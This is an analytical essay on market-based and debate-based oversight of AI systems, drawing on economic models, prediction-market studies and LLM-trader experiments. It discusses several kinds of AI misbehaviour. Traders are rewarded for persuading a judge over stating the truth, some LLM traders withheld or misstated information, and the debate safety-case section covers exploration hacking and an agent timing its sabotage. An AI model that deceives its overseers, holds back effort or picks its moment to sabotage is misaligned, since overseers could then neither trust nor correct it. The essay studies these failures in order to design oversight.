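Another objection is that judging is harder in market making than in debate. A debate judge only has to decide which of two arguments is better, while the person in market making has to reach the right view from the trader's arguments, without an opponent who has a stake in the answer.

Suppose the question is what 1,024 numbers add up to, and each argument can add only two figures. As in the earlier example about primes, a debate can halve the list repeatedly and reach a single number in ten rounds. In market making, the person has no reason to trust the trader's figure for either half, so they have to follow all 1,023 additions. The reader who raised this objection compared debate to the complexity class PSPACE and market making to the smaller class NP.

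In reply, Hubinger proposed letting the trader quote the market maker's own predictions. The trader might point out that the market maker predicts 300 for the first half of the list and 450 for the second, so the total must be 750. The person then only has to check one addition. If the market maker is right about lists of one number, and any wrong total gives the trader a profitable correction, a fully trained market maker will be right about lists of two, then four, and so on. Hubinger argued that this extends to any problem a computer can solve.

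The reply relies on people trusting predictions they cannot check. A reader gave the example of a market maker that wrongly believes both that 8 − 5 = 2 and that 2 + 5 = 8. The trader can use each claim to support the other. This cannot happen if every claim rests on a simpler one, as when adding a list of numbers. But it is much less clear what the simpler versions of "Is this plan safe?" would be. In a debate, the opponent can point out a circular argument, as long as the circle is short.

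Hubinger accepted that people would have to break questions into smaller ones. He thought this was possible in principle for any question a computer can answer, but his critic doubted that people could do it in practice. Another reader pointed out that early mistakes could also spoil the training. If each of the 1,023 additions has a 0.1% chance of error, there is a 64% chance that at least one is wrong. If one is, the correct total may score worse than an incorrect one.

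Hubinger also concedes that some false arguments may convince people more than any true one, even after hearing every counterargument. As a partial remedy, the trader could question a saved copy of its earlier self to expose a lie, much as Barnes and Christiano's rules allow in debate. He tentatively thinks market making would probably do better than debate because it considers every convincing argument, not only those for two positions.

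### A persuasive fact without its context

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh use a small example to show how a market can discourage correction even when every statement in it is true. A buyer has to estimate the probability of an event and starts at 0.1. The seller knows a fact that would raise the buyer's estimate to 0.4, as well as some context that weakens that fact. A buyer who heard both would settle on 0.2.

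The buyer's score is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. If the event happens, the persuasive fact alone raises the score by ln(0.4/0.1) = ln 4, or about 1.39. The fact and context together raise it by ln(0.2/0.1) = ln 2, or about 0.69.

Before the outcome is known, the buyer has to average over both possibilities, using the probability they now believe. The estimated gain from the fact alone is

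0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) = 0.311,

and the estimated gain from the fact and context together is

0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) = 0.044.

A seller who receives the buyer's estimated gain therefore earns seven times as much by leaving out the context. But the seller knows that the probability is really 0.2, and at that probability the fact alone makes the buyer worse off:

0.2 × ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.8 × ln(0.6/0.9) = −0.047.

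| What the buyer hears | Buyer's new estimate | Gain as the buyer estimates it | Gain given everything the seller knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact alone | 0.4 | 0.311 | −0.047 |
| The fact and its context | 0.2 | 0.044 | 0.044 |

The seller has an incentive to mislead because the buyer pays according to an estimate made without the context. If the payment depended on the actual outcome instead, selling the fact alone would lose the seller money on average.

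The example also assumes the buyer does not know what to ask for. In Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's figures, the context might instead have been favourable, which would have raised the estimate to 0.5. A buyer who knew the seller had the context could reason that the seller would have mentioned it if it were favourable, and so lower the estimate to 0.2. A person overseeing a more capable AI system will often not know what context is missing.

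### Letting the buyer pay for advice about what to buy

A rival seller could offer the missing context. To a buyer who has heard only the persuasive fact, it is worth

0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) = 0.092.

But the buyer has to see the context to know this, and after seeing it they no longer need to pay. Economists call this the buyer's inspection paradox. An earlier design, the Information Bazaar, addressed it by having a language model inspect the information for the buyer and pass on only what it decides to buy. Without inspection, the buyer in this example would pay at most 0.044, because the context might turn out to be favourable and change little. Inspection therefore doubles what a corrector can charge for the unfavourable context.

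But the language model may also lack context. In Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's recursive inspection protocol, it can buy more information from the market to help it judge whether the first information is worth buying. Another model can help with that purchase, and so on to a fixed depth. The deepest purchase comes first, and each model keeps the information that the deeper ones bought.

A choice between rice, raw legumes and boiled legumes illustrates why the models have to keep this information. One seller offers the fact that legumes are toxic, and another the fact that rice is unhealthy. A deeper seller offers the fact that boiling removes the toxins. If the buyer uses the fact about boiling only to choose which of the other facts to buy, and then forgets it, the safest choice is rice. A buyer who remembers it will choose boiled legumes, the best option.

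Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that a perfectly rational buyer who has not yet seen any offers would expect to do at least as well with this protocol as with any other protocol in which a decision can use deeper information only if the buyer has paid for it. The buyer's purchases may still not be the best in hindsight, because it would always have been cheaper to buy the decisive fact and skip the advice that led to it. The proof also takes the sellers' offers as given, so it does not show that anyone will offer the missing context.

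Each extra level of inspection costs money, because sellers have to prepare more offers and a model has to read them. With ten sellers and three levels, the model may have to read 30 offers for one decision. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh consider the protocol unsuitable when information is expensive to produce, as it is when training AI models. They built a working server for it but did not test whether it improves people's decisions.

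Inspection also cannot make a correction worth more than the decision it improves. Suppose each unit of log score is worth $1,000 to the buyer, so the context is worth about $92. If finding it costs $200, no seller will look for it. A hundred such buyers would together gain about $9,200, but the first to buy the information could pass it on for free. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh list cheap copying among the known flaws of information markets, and recursive inspection does not remove it.

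### Paying for information once all of it is in

For training, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose waiting until the copies of a model have finished adding information. A human evaluator then uses everything the evaluator has learned to work out how much each addition improved the decision. Each copy's reward is the improvement from its addition minus the addition's cost.

In the example, suppose the first copy gives only the persuasive fact. A second copy can then add the context and earn 0.092, which leaves the first with −0.047. If the first copy instead gives both, it earns 0.044 and the second has nothing to add. They prove that, at equilibrium, the first copy gives information that no later copy can profit from extending, once possible replies are taken into account, and the others stay silent.

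This depends on the cost of adding the context being low. If adding it costs 0.1, a copy that corrects the first would lose 0.008, so no copy does. The evaluator then never receives the context, and the first copy earns 0.311 for a fact that made the decision worse.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh concede a related shortfall, giving the example of a true claim that would cost 100 to defend in a decision worth only 1. They hope to prove that the buyer's loss can never exceed the cost of defending the best information. In their example that limit would be 100, which guarantees nothing because the buyer can lose only 1. The limit would be useful when the decision is worth much more than the cost of defence.

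The scheme could also fail if copies cooperate. It is not zero-sum, so a fixed group of copies might do best by protecting one another's rewards. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore want a new copy to always be able to join and expose the others.

### Tests with language models as traders

The 2025 experiments by Gho and colleagues covered 16 models and five tests of factual knowledge, common sense and moral judgement. The baseline was the market maker's first answer. Performance improved on average, but the changes varied widely by model and test. Qwen3 8B improved by 11 to 18 percentage points on every test. Llama 70B gained 17 points on a test of common misconceptions but lost 1.6 on questions about justice. The 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss model got slightly worse on four of the five tests.

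The baseline is weak because it allowed only one attempt, while the market maker could revise its answer up to nine times. Gho and colleagues also report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate, although in some cases debate improved more over its own baseline. The trader in these experiments had no money, staked nothing and paid no fee.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the same researchers, adds a budget for the traders. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B each started with $100 of simulated money and bet on which of two answers to each of 50 questions was correct. Their gains and losses carried over from one question to the next. The researchers told some copies to work out the correct answer and bet against it. They compared this market with a debate in which the copies read one another's reasoning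 before giving final answers.

| Honest copies | Adversarial copies | Market accuracy | Debate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

A single copy working alone got 70.2% right, more than any of these markets. Even a market with ten honest copies did no better than one copy, because they made the same mistakes. The correlation between their errors was 0.70, and by the researchers' formula the market therefore had the forecasting power of

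10/(1 + 9 × 0.70) = 1.4

independent forecasters. Increasing the number of copies to 40 made no difference. When all the traders share an error, none of them has a reason to bet against it, however large the reward. Mixing in a different family of models raised the figure to about 2.2.

A trader who sees the error may not have enough money to correct it. Under this market's rules, a copy that is 95% sure of an answer priced at 0.10 stakes $85. This raises the price only to about 0.62, and the next traders can push it back down.

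Begin and colleagues found that, with two honest copies and eight adversarial ones, the market's accuracy rose from 55% to 77% when the adversarial copies skipped bets after the price of the true answer had passed 0.65. The researchers call this self-deterrence, but they programmed the rule. The result shows that the market improves when adversarial copies stop betting, but not that the cost of betting would make them stop.

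*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested whether traders reveal what they know when each has only part of the information. Three language models, each with £1,000 of simulated money, took turns trading on whether a company would reach a profit target, which depended on three facts. Together the traders always knew enough to be certain of the answer, but each had to infer the missing information from the others' trades.

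In the hardest version, the answer was yes if exactly two of the three facts were true. All three were true, and each trader could see two of them. The first trader could not tell whether the third fact was true, so the price should have stayed at 0.5. The second trader was in the same position and should also have left it there. But if the fact that the first two traders could both see had been false, the second trader could have worked out the answer and moved the price. The third trader could therefore infer that this fact was true and move the price to zero.

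The models rarely managed this. In the first 1,772 markets, the median market probability for the correct answer was nearly 1 in the two easiest versions, but only 0.5 in the hardest. Galanis then ran 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the leading models in April 2026, though more capable models have come out since.

| Final price in the hardest version | First group of models | April 2026 models |
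|---|---|---|
| Close to the truth | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| Close to 0.5 | 37.6% | 66.0% |
| Confidently wrong | 30.3% | 10.4% |

Letting the traders post public comments did not make the markets more accurate. The traders' private notes averaged 84 words and their public comments 40, and another model that reviewed the comments found that some traders withheld or misstated what they knew. Telling them to maximise only their immediate profit had no clear effect on this behaviour. Galanis changed only the prompt, so the result is little evidence about whether Hubinger could train a myopic trader, but it suggests that an instruction is not enough.

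Stakes may still help to show how confident a model is. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, asked three models to predict whether six others would answer maths and logic questions correctly. The three predictors were right 81.5% of the time when betting a fictional currency and 79.1% when only predicting, a difference that could be due to chance. But larger bets were more often right: 168 of the 170 largest (99%) were correct, compared with 74% of the smallest. The models in the comparison group did not rate their confidence, so the experiment cannot show whether asking for a rating would have worked as well.

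None of these traders had to pay to search for information or give up a better use of their money. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) comes closest to testing this. It studied long-dated contracts with GPT-5.2 traders who could earn a return elsewhere. In pilot runs, traders instructed to avoid risk rarely entered the market, so the researcher left them out of the main experiment to focus on active traders. That choice makes sense for studying how trades set prices, but it excludes the correctors who decided that trading wasn't worthwhile.

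### Paying for agreement with the judge

Begin and colleagues, Galanis, and Todasco all settled their bets using answers that the researchers knew. Market-based oversight is meant for questions whose answers nobody can look up, so a judge's opinion has to settle the market instead.

Suppose a trader moves the price from p to r, and the judge will rule yes with probability j. Under the logarithmic payment rule described earlier, the trader's average reward is proportional to

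j × ln(r/p) + (1 − j) × ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)).

This is highest when r = j, so the most profitable price is the probability that the judge will say yes. The probability that the answer really is yes does not appear in the formula and matters only as far as it affects the judge.

For example, a market asks whether a plan is safe, and the price is 0.5. A trader knows that the plan has a dangerous flaw, but the judge has only a 40% chance of noticing it, and so a 60% chance of calling the plan safe. If the constant in the payment rule is 100, the trader's average rewards are as follows.

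| Trader moves the price to | If the true answer settles the market | If the judge settles the market |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +64 | −112 |
| 0.60 | −22 | +2 |

The trader loses 112 on average by moving the price towards the truth and gains 2 by moving it away.

In Hubinger's scheme, the trader can also try to change the judge's mind. If a clear explanation would raise the judge's chance of noticing the flaw to 80%, the trader can move the price to 0.2 and earn 19 on average, so the explanation is worth writing if it costs less than 19. But the trader's reward depends on how much an argument affects the judge, so a trader with a misleading argument that makes the judge 90% likely to call the plan safe can earn 37 by moving the price to 0.9.

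Random mistakes by the judge do less damage than mistakes that a seller can cause. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (2026) describes an auction in which AI models compete to perform a task. An evaluator's pass-or-fail verdict, which the paper treats as a noisy substitute for the truth, determines the payment. The sellers' own estimates of success do not affect the payment, because sellers could exaggerate them.

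Suppose the evaluator passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. A seller that raises its accuracy from 60% to 80% raises its pass rate only from 66% to 78%. The evaluator's mistakes reduce the reward for improving but don't eliminate it. The seller could reach the same 78% by leaving its accuracy at 60% and making its wrong answers convincing enough that the evaluator passes 60% of them. It will do this if it costs less than improving accuracy.

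Investigating a random sample of questions more thoroughly could reduce this problem. In the unsafe-plan example, suppose an investigation that always finds the flaw replaces the judge's verdict with probability k, and traders do not know in advance which questions will be investigated. The chance of a "safe" ruling is then 0.6 × (1 − k). This falls below the current price of 0.5 when k exceeds 1/6, so the trader can profit by lowering the price. If half the questions are investigated, the best price is 0.3 and the trader earns about 8 on average, still far less than the 64 available when the true answer settles the market. This approach also requires investigators who can find flaws that the judge would miss.

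## Waiting for others and for settlement

A corrector can do nothing for months even when it is certain of an error and confident that it will eventually be paid for exposing it. It may need others to act before anything changes, and its money may earn nothing in the meantime. Economists have studied both causes of delay in financial markets, and prediction markets show how much they matter in practice.

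### Why traders wait for one another

In *Synchronization risk and delayed arbitrage*, Abreu and Brunnermeier (2002) describe a market in which each trader waits because nobody knows when the others will act. They call this uncertainty synchronisation risk. Unlike noise trader risk, it does not depend on the price getting worse.

In their model, an asset becomes overpriced by a fraction β. Traders notice one after another over a period η, and none knows whether they were among the first or the last. No trader can correct the price alone, because each can take only a limited position and other investors mistake small sales for random fluctuations. The price falls only when a share κ of the traders have bet against it. Until then, each trader betting against it pays a holding cost c per month, such as the fee for borrowing shares. The other investors gradually lose confidence, so κ declines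 steadily from κ₀ to zero over a time T, after which the price corrects even if nobody has traded.

A trader who acts too early wastes money on holding costs, and one who acts too late misses the profit. The best moment to act is when

hβ = c,

where h is the chance per month, as the trader sees it, that the correction is about to happen. If the asset is 10% overpriced and a position costs 2.5% a month to hold, the trader waits until h reaches 25% a month. But h depends on the other traders, and the longer they wait, the lower it is.

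In the simplest case, traders have no prior idea of when the error began. Each then waits

T − (β/c)(T + ηκ₀)/(ηκ₀)

after noticing it, and the price corrects after

T[1 − β/(cηκ₀)].

If the first expression is zero or negative, traders act as soon as they notice.

Suppose it takes 12 months for all the traders to notice a 10% error, correcting it initially requires half of them to act, and it would disappear by itself after 36 months. With a holding cost of 2.5% a month, each trader waits eight months after noticing the error, and the price corrects after 12 months. By then every trader knows about the error but only a third have acted, which is enough because the required share, κ, has fallen from a half to a third. The other two-thirds waited too long and earn nothing. If every trader had acted as soon as they noticed the error, the price would have corrected after about five months.

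| Change from the starting case | Each trader waits | The price corrects after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 12 months |
| Holding a position costs 2% a month | 1 month | 6 months |
| The asset is only 5% overpriced | 22 months | 24 months |
| Three-quarters of traders must act at first | 16 months | 20 months |
| Traders take 24 months to notice | 20 months | 24 months |

A trader who has already acted would like to tell the others about the mispricing, since a quicker correction saves holding costs. But traders who know nothing would also like to move the price, so Abreu and Brunnermeier doubt that anyone would believe such announcements. They also point out that traders have a reason to use the kind of information others are using and to ignore more important facts that nobody else is acting on.

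### When AI assessors would wait

There seems to be no research on whether people who assess AI systems wait for one another to object, but the model suggests when they might. Suppose a developer will delay a release only if at least three of its five assessors object. With the gains and losses in the report's original example, objecting is worthwhile for an assessor only if the chance of success is above 47%. An assessor who thinks each of the other four has a 60% chance of objecting will estimate an 82% chance that at least two of them object, and will object too. An assessor who thinks each has a 30% chance will estimate 35%, and stay silent. The evidence about the AI system could be the same in both cases. If all five assessors reason alike, they can make either expectation come true by acting on it.

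Assessors may have even less reason to hurry than traders. A trader who acts after the correction earns nothing, while an assessor who stays silent still benefits if the others stop a dangerous release. But assessors can show one another evidence, and a failure that anyone can reproduce is more believable than a trader's tip. Confidentiality agreements can remove this advantage. A developer could help by letting assessors lodge objections that take effect only if two others lodge the same one, so nobody has to object alone.

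The problem disappears when one valid counterexample settles the matter. A single working jailbreak wins a bounty, and a single invalid line invalidates a formal proof. A bounty hunter who finds a flaw also has a strong reason to report it quickly, because someone else may report it first. A debater has only one opponent, so that opponent cannot wait for someone else to expose the debater's errors.

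Prediction markets fall in between. In the simulated markets that Begin and colleagues ran, a confident trader with $100 could move a price only part of the way to the truth, so a full correction needed other traders to join in. But when the true answer settles the market, the trader gets paid whether or not others joined in. A fixed settlement date therefore removes much of the synchronisation risk, though the trader still has to wait until that date.

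### What it costs to tie up money

Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens within three years. It costs 5 cents, and a trader knows that the event will not happen. To bet against it, the trader buys the opposite contract for 95 cents and collects $1 at the end. The annual return is

(1/0.95)^(1/3) − 1 = 1.7%.

The same 95 cents would grow to about $1.07 at 4% a year. Any safe asset that pays more than 1.7% a year is a better investment than correcting the 5-cent price. Polymarket, a large blockchain-based prediction market, pays 4% a year on positions in some of its long-running markets.

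| Time until settlement | Annual return from correcting a worthless 5-cent contract | Price below which correcting it earns less than 4% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 85% | 0.3 cents |
| 1 year | 5.3% | 3.8 cents |
| 3 years | 1.7% | 11.1 cents |
| 10 years | 0.5% | 32.4 cents |

A contract that settles in ten years could therefore trade at 32 cents even if every trader knew it was worthless. A trader could make money sooner if the price fell early, but the price is unlikely to fall while everyone else is making the same calculation.

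*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) describes a Polymarket contract that would pay $1 if Jesus Christ did not return in 2025. For months, it sold for about 96 cents. A buyer would have earned about 4.2%, but only by leaving the money there for most of the year. Read as a probability, the price implied a 4% chance of the Second Coming, but a trader who was certain it would not happen would also have paid roughly that price.

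Gebele and Matthes then looked for the same effect across thousands of Polymarket contracts priced at 90 cents or more. On average, these contracts paid out more than their prices implied, and the gap grew by about 1.7 cents for every 100 days left until settlement. Traders seemed to require an average return of 3% to 7% a year for tying up their money, depending on the estimation method. Allowing for that return removed 48% to 88% of the growth in the gap. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) report in *Crowds Believe in You* that earlier research also found markets overprice unlikely outcomes, and more so when settlement is further away.

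These estimates probably overstate the effect. Gebele and Matthes left out markets whose prices later reversed sharply, which removes many cases where a seemingly near-certain contract turned out to be worthless. Some of the remaining contracts may also have been less certain than they looked. The simulations in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* suggest that tied-up money distorts prices less than economists believed, and that much of the apparent error reflects real uncertainty.

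The effect on participation was larger in those simulations. The AI traders put 74.9% of their wealth into markets that settled soon but only 16.9% into long-dated ones. When the market paid interest on their positions, the share in long-dated markets rose to 61.6%. In the three-year example, 4% interest would raise the annual return on correcting the price from 1.7% to about 5.8%, so the correction would be worth making.

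But paying interest in only some markets can backfire. A trader can earn Polymarket's 4% interest without risk from the event itself by holding both sides of an eligible contract. Gebele and Matthes warn that traders may then demand a higher return before they correct prices in markets that pay no interest, though the two researchers do not yet see clear evidence of this.

Debate avoids the problem because debaters don't tie up money. A market on whether an AI system will prove safe over the next ten years would have the problem, and its price could be badly wrong about a small risk even if every trader agreed on the answer.

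### How quickly traders correct a wrong price

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, deliberately distorted prices to see how long the errors would last. They used Manifold, where users bet with the site's own currency, which at the time could be converted into charitable donations but not cash. They randomly assigned 817 markets to have the price pushed up by five percentage points, pushed down by five, or left alone, which opened a gap of about ten points between the first two groups.

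| Time after the trade | Remaining gap | Share of the gap corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Markets with at least the median number of traders corrected 33% of the gap in a week, compared with 17% for the rest. A smaller experiment in 110 markets, using a currency that users could exchange for dollars, gave broadly similar results over its first week.

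The reward for correcting these errors was tiny. Rasooly and Rozzi used only markets where moving the price by five points cost $2 or less. If a price of 50% was right and they pushed it to 55%, a trader who pushed it back would have gained about ten cents on average. In the dollar markets, the average push cost about $16, and reversing it would have earned about 60 cents. The errors may therefore have lasted because few people thought them worth checking, rather than because settlement was far away. Some traders may also have taken the new price as a sign that someone had information they lacked.

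Traders have much more reason to correct larger errors. Under the logarithmic payment rule with a constant of 100, suppose the true probability is 0.5. If a manipulator pushes the price to 0.6, the trader who moves it back earns about 2 on average. If the manipulator pushes it to 0.8, the error is three times as large, but the trader earns about 22, or eleven times as much. Abreu and Brunnermeier's model likewise predicts that large errors disappear sooner.

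Manipulation can make a market more accurate. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which traders who pushed prices away from the truth attracted informed traders, who profited by correcting them. This works only if informed traders exist. In their own study of 6,150 Manifold markets about whether users would achieve their personal goals, final prices overstated success by 4.4 percentage points, compared with 0.9 points for markets about outside events. The correction came late, and the person whose goal it was accounted for 38% of the movement towards the right answer. If only an AI developer knows about a flaw in its system, there are no other informed traders for a wrong price to attract.

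### Unclaimed profits on Polymarket

Some errors on Polymarket need no special knowledge to spot. If exactly one of three candidates will win an election, a set of one contract on each will pay exactly $1. If the set costs 97 cents, buying it guarantees a profit of 3 cents.

In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in markets that settled between April 2024 and April 2025. Of 17,218 yes-or-no questions, 7,051 had prices at some point that seemed to allow a guaranteed profit. They estimate that traders made almost $40 million from these errors. On individual questions about the US election, traders took only about 1% of the profit they estimated was available. Their estimate of the available profit assumes someone could buy every contract in existence at the current price, so the true share was probably higher.

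The $40 million may also be far too high. Saguillo and colleagues treated purchases up to about an hour apart as a single trade, so they may have counted people who bought one side and then the other after the price had moved. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, required stronger evidence that a trader had locked in a profit. For the same year they found $291,424, less than 1% of the earlier figure. They also excluded one type of trade that the earlier study had counted, worth $10.6 million, because they found that the two sides of a single Polymarket question almost always match exactly.

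Their longer study, covering events listed up to the end of 2025, shows how much waiting matters. Polymarket lets traders immediately exchange certain combinations of "no" contracts for cash and other contracts, but a full set of "yes" contracts pays only at settlement. Traders made an estimated $1.086 million through the exchange and only $32,283 by holding full sets until settlement. In prices from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues counted 36 errors that traders could exploit through the exchange and 2,098 in the opposite direction, for which no exchange exists.

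In a separate count of 624 errors, 366 lasted at least 50 minutes. Among errors whose length the researchers could measure exactly, the median was 16 seconds for those without an exchange and 8 seconds for those with one, though the second figure comes from only five cases. The results fit the idea that traders leave an error alone when correcting it ties up their money, but they do not prove it, because the two kinds of trade differ in other ways. Only 19% of the $1.086 million came from exchanges that returned only cash, and the rest depends partly on how the researchers valued the leftover contracts.

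Errors disappear quickly when traders can get their money back at once. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026) searched more than 75 million records of offered prices from 3,042 basketball markets for moments when both sides of a question together cost less than $1. It found only seven usable cases, which lasted a median of 3.6 seconds.

Traders are slower to correct differences between platforms. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, matched events across ten prediction markets and found that prices for the same event differed by 2% to 4% on average. A trader can buy "yes" on one site and "no" on another, but neither site accepts the other's contracts, so the trader has to hold both until they settle. If the pair costs 97 cents and pays $1, the profit is 3.1%, which is excellent over a month but poor over a year. The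 two sites may also settle the same bet differently. Kalshi, a regulated US market, settles bets on New York's highest temperature using a weather station in Central Park, while Polymarket uses one at LaGuardia Airport, so a trader who took opposite sides could lose both bets.

### Deadlines, bonds and votes

Someone also has to declare the result before a market can pay. Polymarket leaves this to a system called UMA, which accepts a proposed answer unless someone challenges it in time. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, describes the process:

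1. Someone proposes the result and posts a bond, a deposit that they can lose if they are wrong.
2. Anyone can challenge the result within a set window, which can be as short as two hours or as long as 48. Polymarket uses two hours.
3. If nobody challenges it, the result is final. If someone does, holders of UMA's digital token vote, which takes another 48 to 96 hours. Voters on the losing side pay a penalty.

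A challenger normally posts a bond too, and forfeits it if the vote goes the other way. Suppose both bonds are $1,000, the winner receives half of the loser's bond, and preparing a challenge costs $50. The chance of success must then exceed

(50 + 1,000)/(500 + 1,000) = 70%.

An outsider who is 60% sure of winning will not challenge. A trader who would lose $10,000 if the wrong result became final has far more to gain, and needs to be only 9% sure of winning (1,050/11,500). UMA therefore relies heavily on people who already have money in the market. They will challenge doubtful results, but they may also challenge correct ones that would cost them money.

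Challenges are rare. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) counts 2,358 Polymarket questions with a challenge, less than 1% of those that UMA had settled. Most results are probably easy to establish, but the two-hour window for challenges also leaves little time for anyone who is not already watching. At 4% a year, extending it to 48 hours would cost traders with $1 million in a market about $210 in lost interest. That is small compared with the harm from a wrong result, though the delay may matter more to anyone who needs the answer sooner.

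AI oversight would need a much longer window for challenges. Checking whether a sports team won takes minutes, but an embedded assessment can take weeks. If a company gave critics 48 hours to challenge a claim that its model was safe, their silence would be very weak evidence for the claim.

A challenger can also lose the vote despite being right. *SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain-based prediction markets, found that five accounts controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes and that 13 controlled more than 65%, enough to decide a result. If large holders visibly back a wrong answer early, voters who know the truth may be afraid to vote for it, since voting with the minority costs money. This is another case of synchronisation risk, because an honest vote is safe only if enough others vote honestly too.

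In March 2025, UMA voters settled a Polymarket question about whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with Donald Trump before April. They chose "yes", although the two governments did not sign a deal until 30 April. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a report by the news site The Block that Polymarket called the settlement an "unprecedented" attack by a large holder of UMA tokens. Traders who had correctly bet on "no" lost their money.

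Sometimes the rules make a correct result impossible, so no bond or vote can produce one. The 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship had two winners, Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi, but Saguillo and colleagues note that Polymarket's rules allowed only one winning answer.

AI judges could settle simple questions faster. Kota gave three language models the same search results and asked them to settle 1,189 questions from Kalshi. A vote weighted by the models' confidence was right 83.4% of the time, slightly better than the best single model. When the models read one another's answers and could revise their own, accuracy fell to about 76%, because some models switched from correct answers to wrong ones that other models had given confidently. Kota therefore suggests settling a question automatically only when all three models independently agree with high confidence, and sending the rest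 to people. This rule covered 47% of the questions and was right on 97.9% of those. It would still have settled about 12 questions wrongly, so traders would need a chance to challenge the automatic results as well.

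## Decisions taken before the correction arrives

A challenge that succeeds on the third day may earn the challenger a reward, but the correction comes too late for anyone who acted on the wrong answer on the first day.

### How many errors survive until the decision

Suppose corrections arrive at a constant rate and take 48 hours on average. Correctors then expose about one in 48 of the remaining errors each hour. If S is the share of errors that remain after t hours,

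dS/dt = −S/48,

and therefore

S = e^(−t/48).

If the decision is made at 24 hours, S is e^(−0.5), so about 61% of errors are still uncorrected and affect it. Reducing that share to 5% would mean delaying the decision until 48 × ln 20 hours, or about six days.

A constant rate is a reasonable assumption when many people check independently and every error is equally easy to notice. Otherwise, results can differ greatly even with the same 48-hour average.

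| How corrections arrive, with a 48-hour average in each case | Errors left at 24 hours | Errors left at 144 hours |
|---|---|---|
| At a constant rate | 61% | 5% |
| 80% of errors are easy (10 hours on average) and 20% are hard (200 hours) | 25% | 10% |
| Every correction takes exactly 48 hours | 100% | 0% |

When errors differ in difficulty, the easy ones get corrected first and progress then slows. In Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment on Manifold, for example, traders closed 25% of the artificial price gap in the first week. If they had kept closing 25% of the remaining gap each week, they would have closed 92% of the original gap within 60 days, but they closed only 44%.

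The average correction time also leaves out errors that nobody ever corrects. If 30% of errors are never corrected and the 48-hour average covers only the rest, 72% of all errors are still uncorrected when the decision is made at 24 hours.

### When a late correction is good enough

Late corrections do little harm if each decision is small and the AI system learns from its mistakes before making many more. Buhl and colleagues rely on this in their safety case for debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. They use a definition of "low stakes" that Paul Christiano proposed in 2021. The stakes are low if H × k is small compared with everything that could be lost, where H is the most harm that one decision can do and k is the number of decisions the system makes before developers retrain it. If one decision can cost at most $100 and developers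 retrain the system every 50 decisions, a new bad habit can do at most $5,000 of damage before retraining.

With a perfect training signal, the total loss over T decisions, compared with a fully aligned system, grows no faster than Hk√T, so the average loss per decision shrinks as the system makes more decisions. But if debate rewards the wrong answer in a fraction ε of cases, the total loss can increase by up to a further HεT. This adds up to Hε per decision, which doesn't shrink with more training.

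The safety case concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It works in a datacentre with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours, doing what would take a person one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. They train the agent through debate beforehand, and continue to debate its actions and retrain it while it is in use. The argument has four steps:

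1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps that fraction small while the agent is in use.
4. An agent that makes so few errors cannot cause unacceptable harm.

Scores can also stop improving because of exploration hacking, in which the agent avoids some winning replies, so a plateau alone is not enough to support the claim about training. Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing the claimant and training its opponent further. If the claimant's reward hardly falls, the claimant was probably not holding much back. This test could mislead if the opponent, usually a copy of the same model, was also holding back.

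The claim about wrong answers requires reliable human input as well as a protocol that obfuscated arguments cannot defeat. Random mistakes by judges should average out over training, but a model can learn to exploit a consistent bias. People cannot judge every debate, so another model has to imitate them. Developers would have to show that people's judgements are mostly right and that the model imitates them accurately. They could test judges on maths problems with known answers, though good results might not carry over to other questions. Buhl and colleagues expect human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

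For the last step, they propose estimating how many bad actions it would take to sabotage the research, and how likely the agent is to take that many in one run. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions and 0.1% of actions are bad, which gives one bad action per run on average. If sabotage takes five bad actions and they occur independently, the agent could sabotage about 0.4% of runs. But an agent that took five bad actions in every fifth run and none in the others would have the same average, and could sabotage 20% of runs. A low average therefore doesn't show that sabotage is unlikely if the agent can choose when to misbehave.

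If a single bad action is enough, sabotage is possible in 63% of runs even when errors are independent. The safety case therefore does not cover severe, irreversible actions. For such actions, the last step fails by definition, and continued training does not help because it comes after the damage. A model could behave well in every debate until it had the chance to take one.

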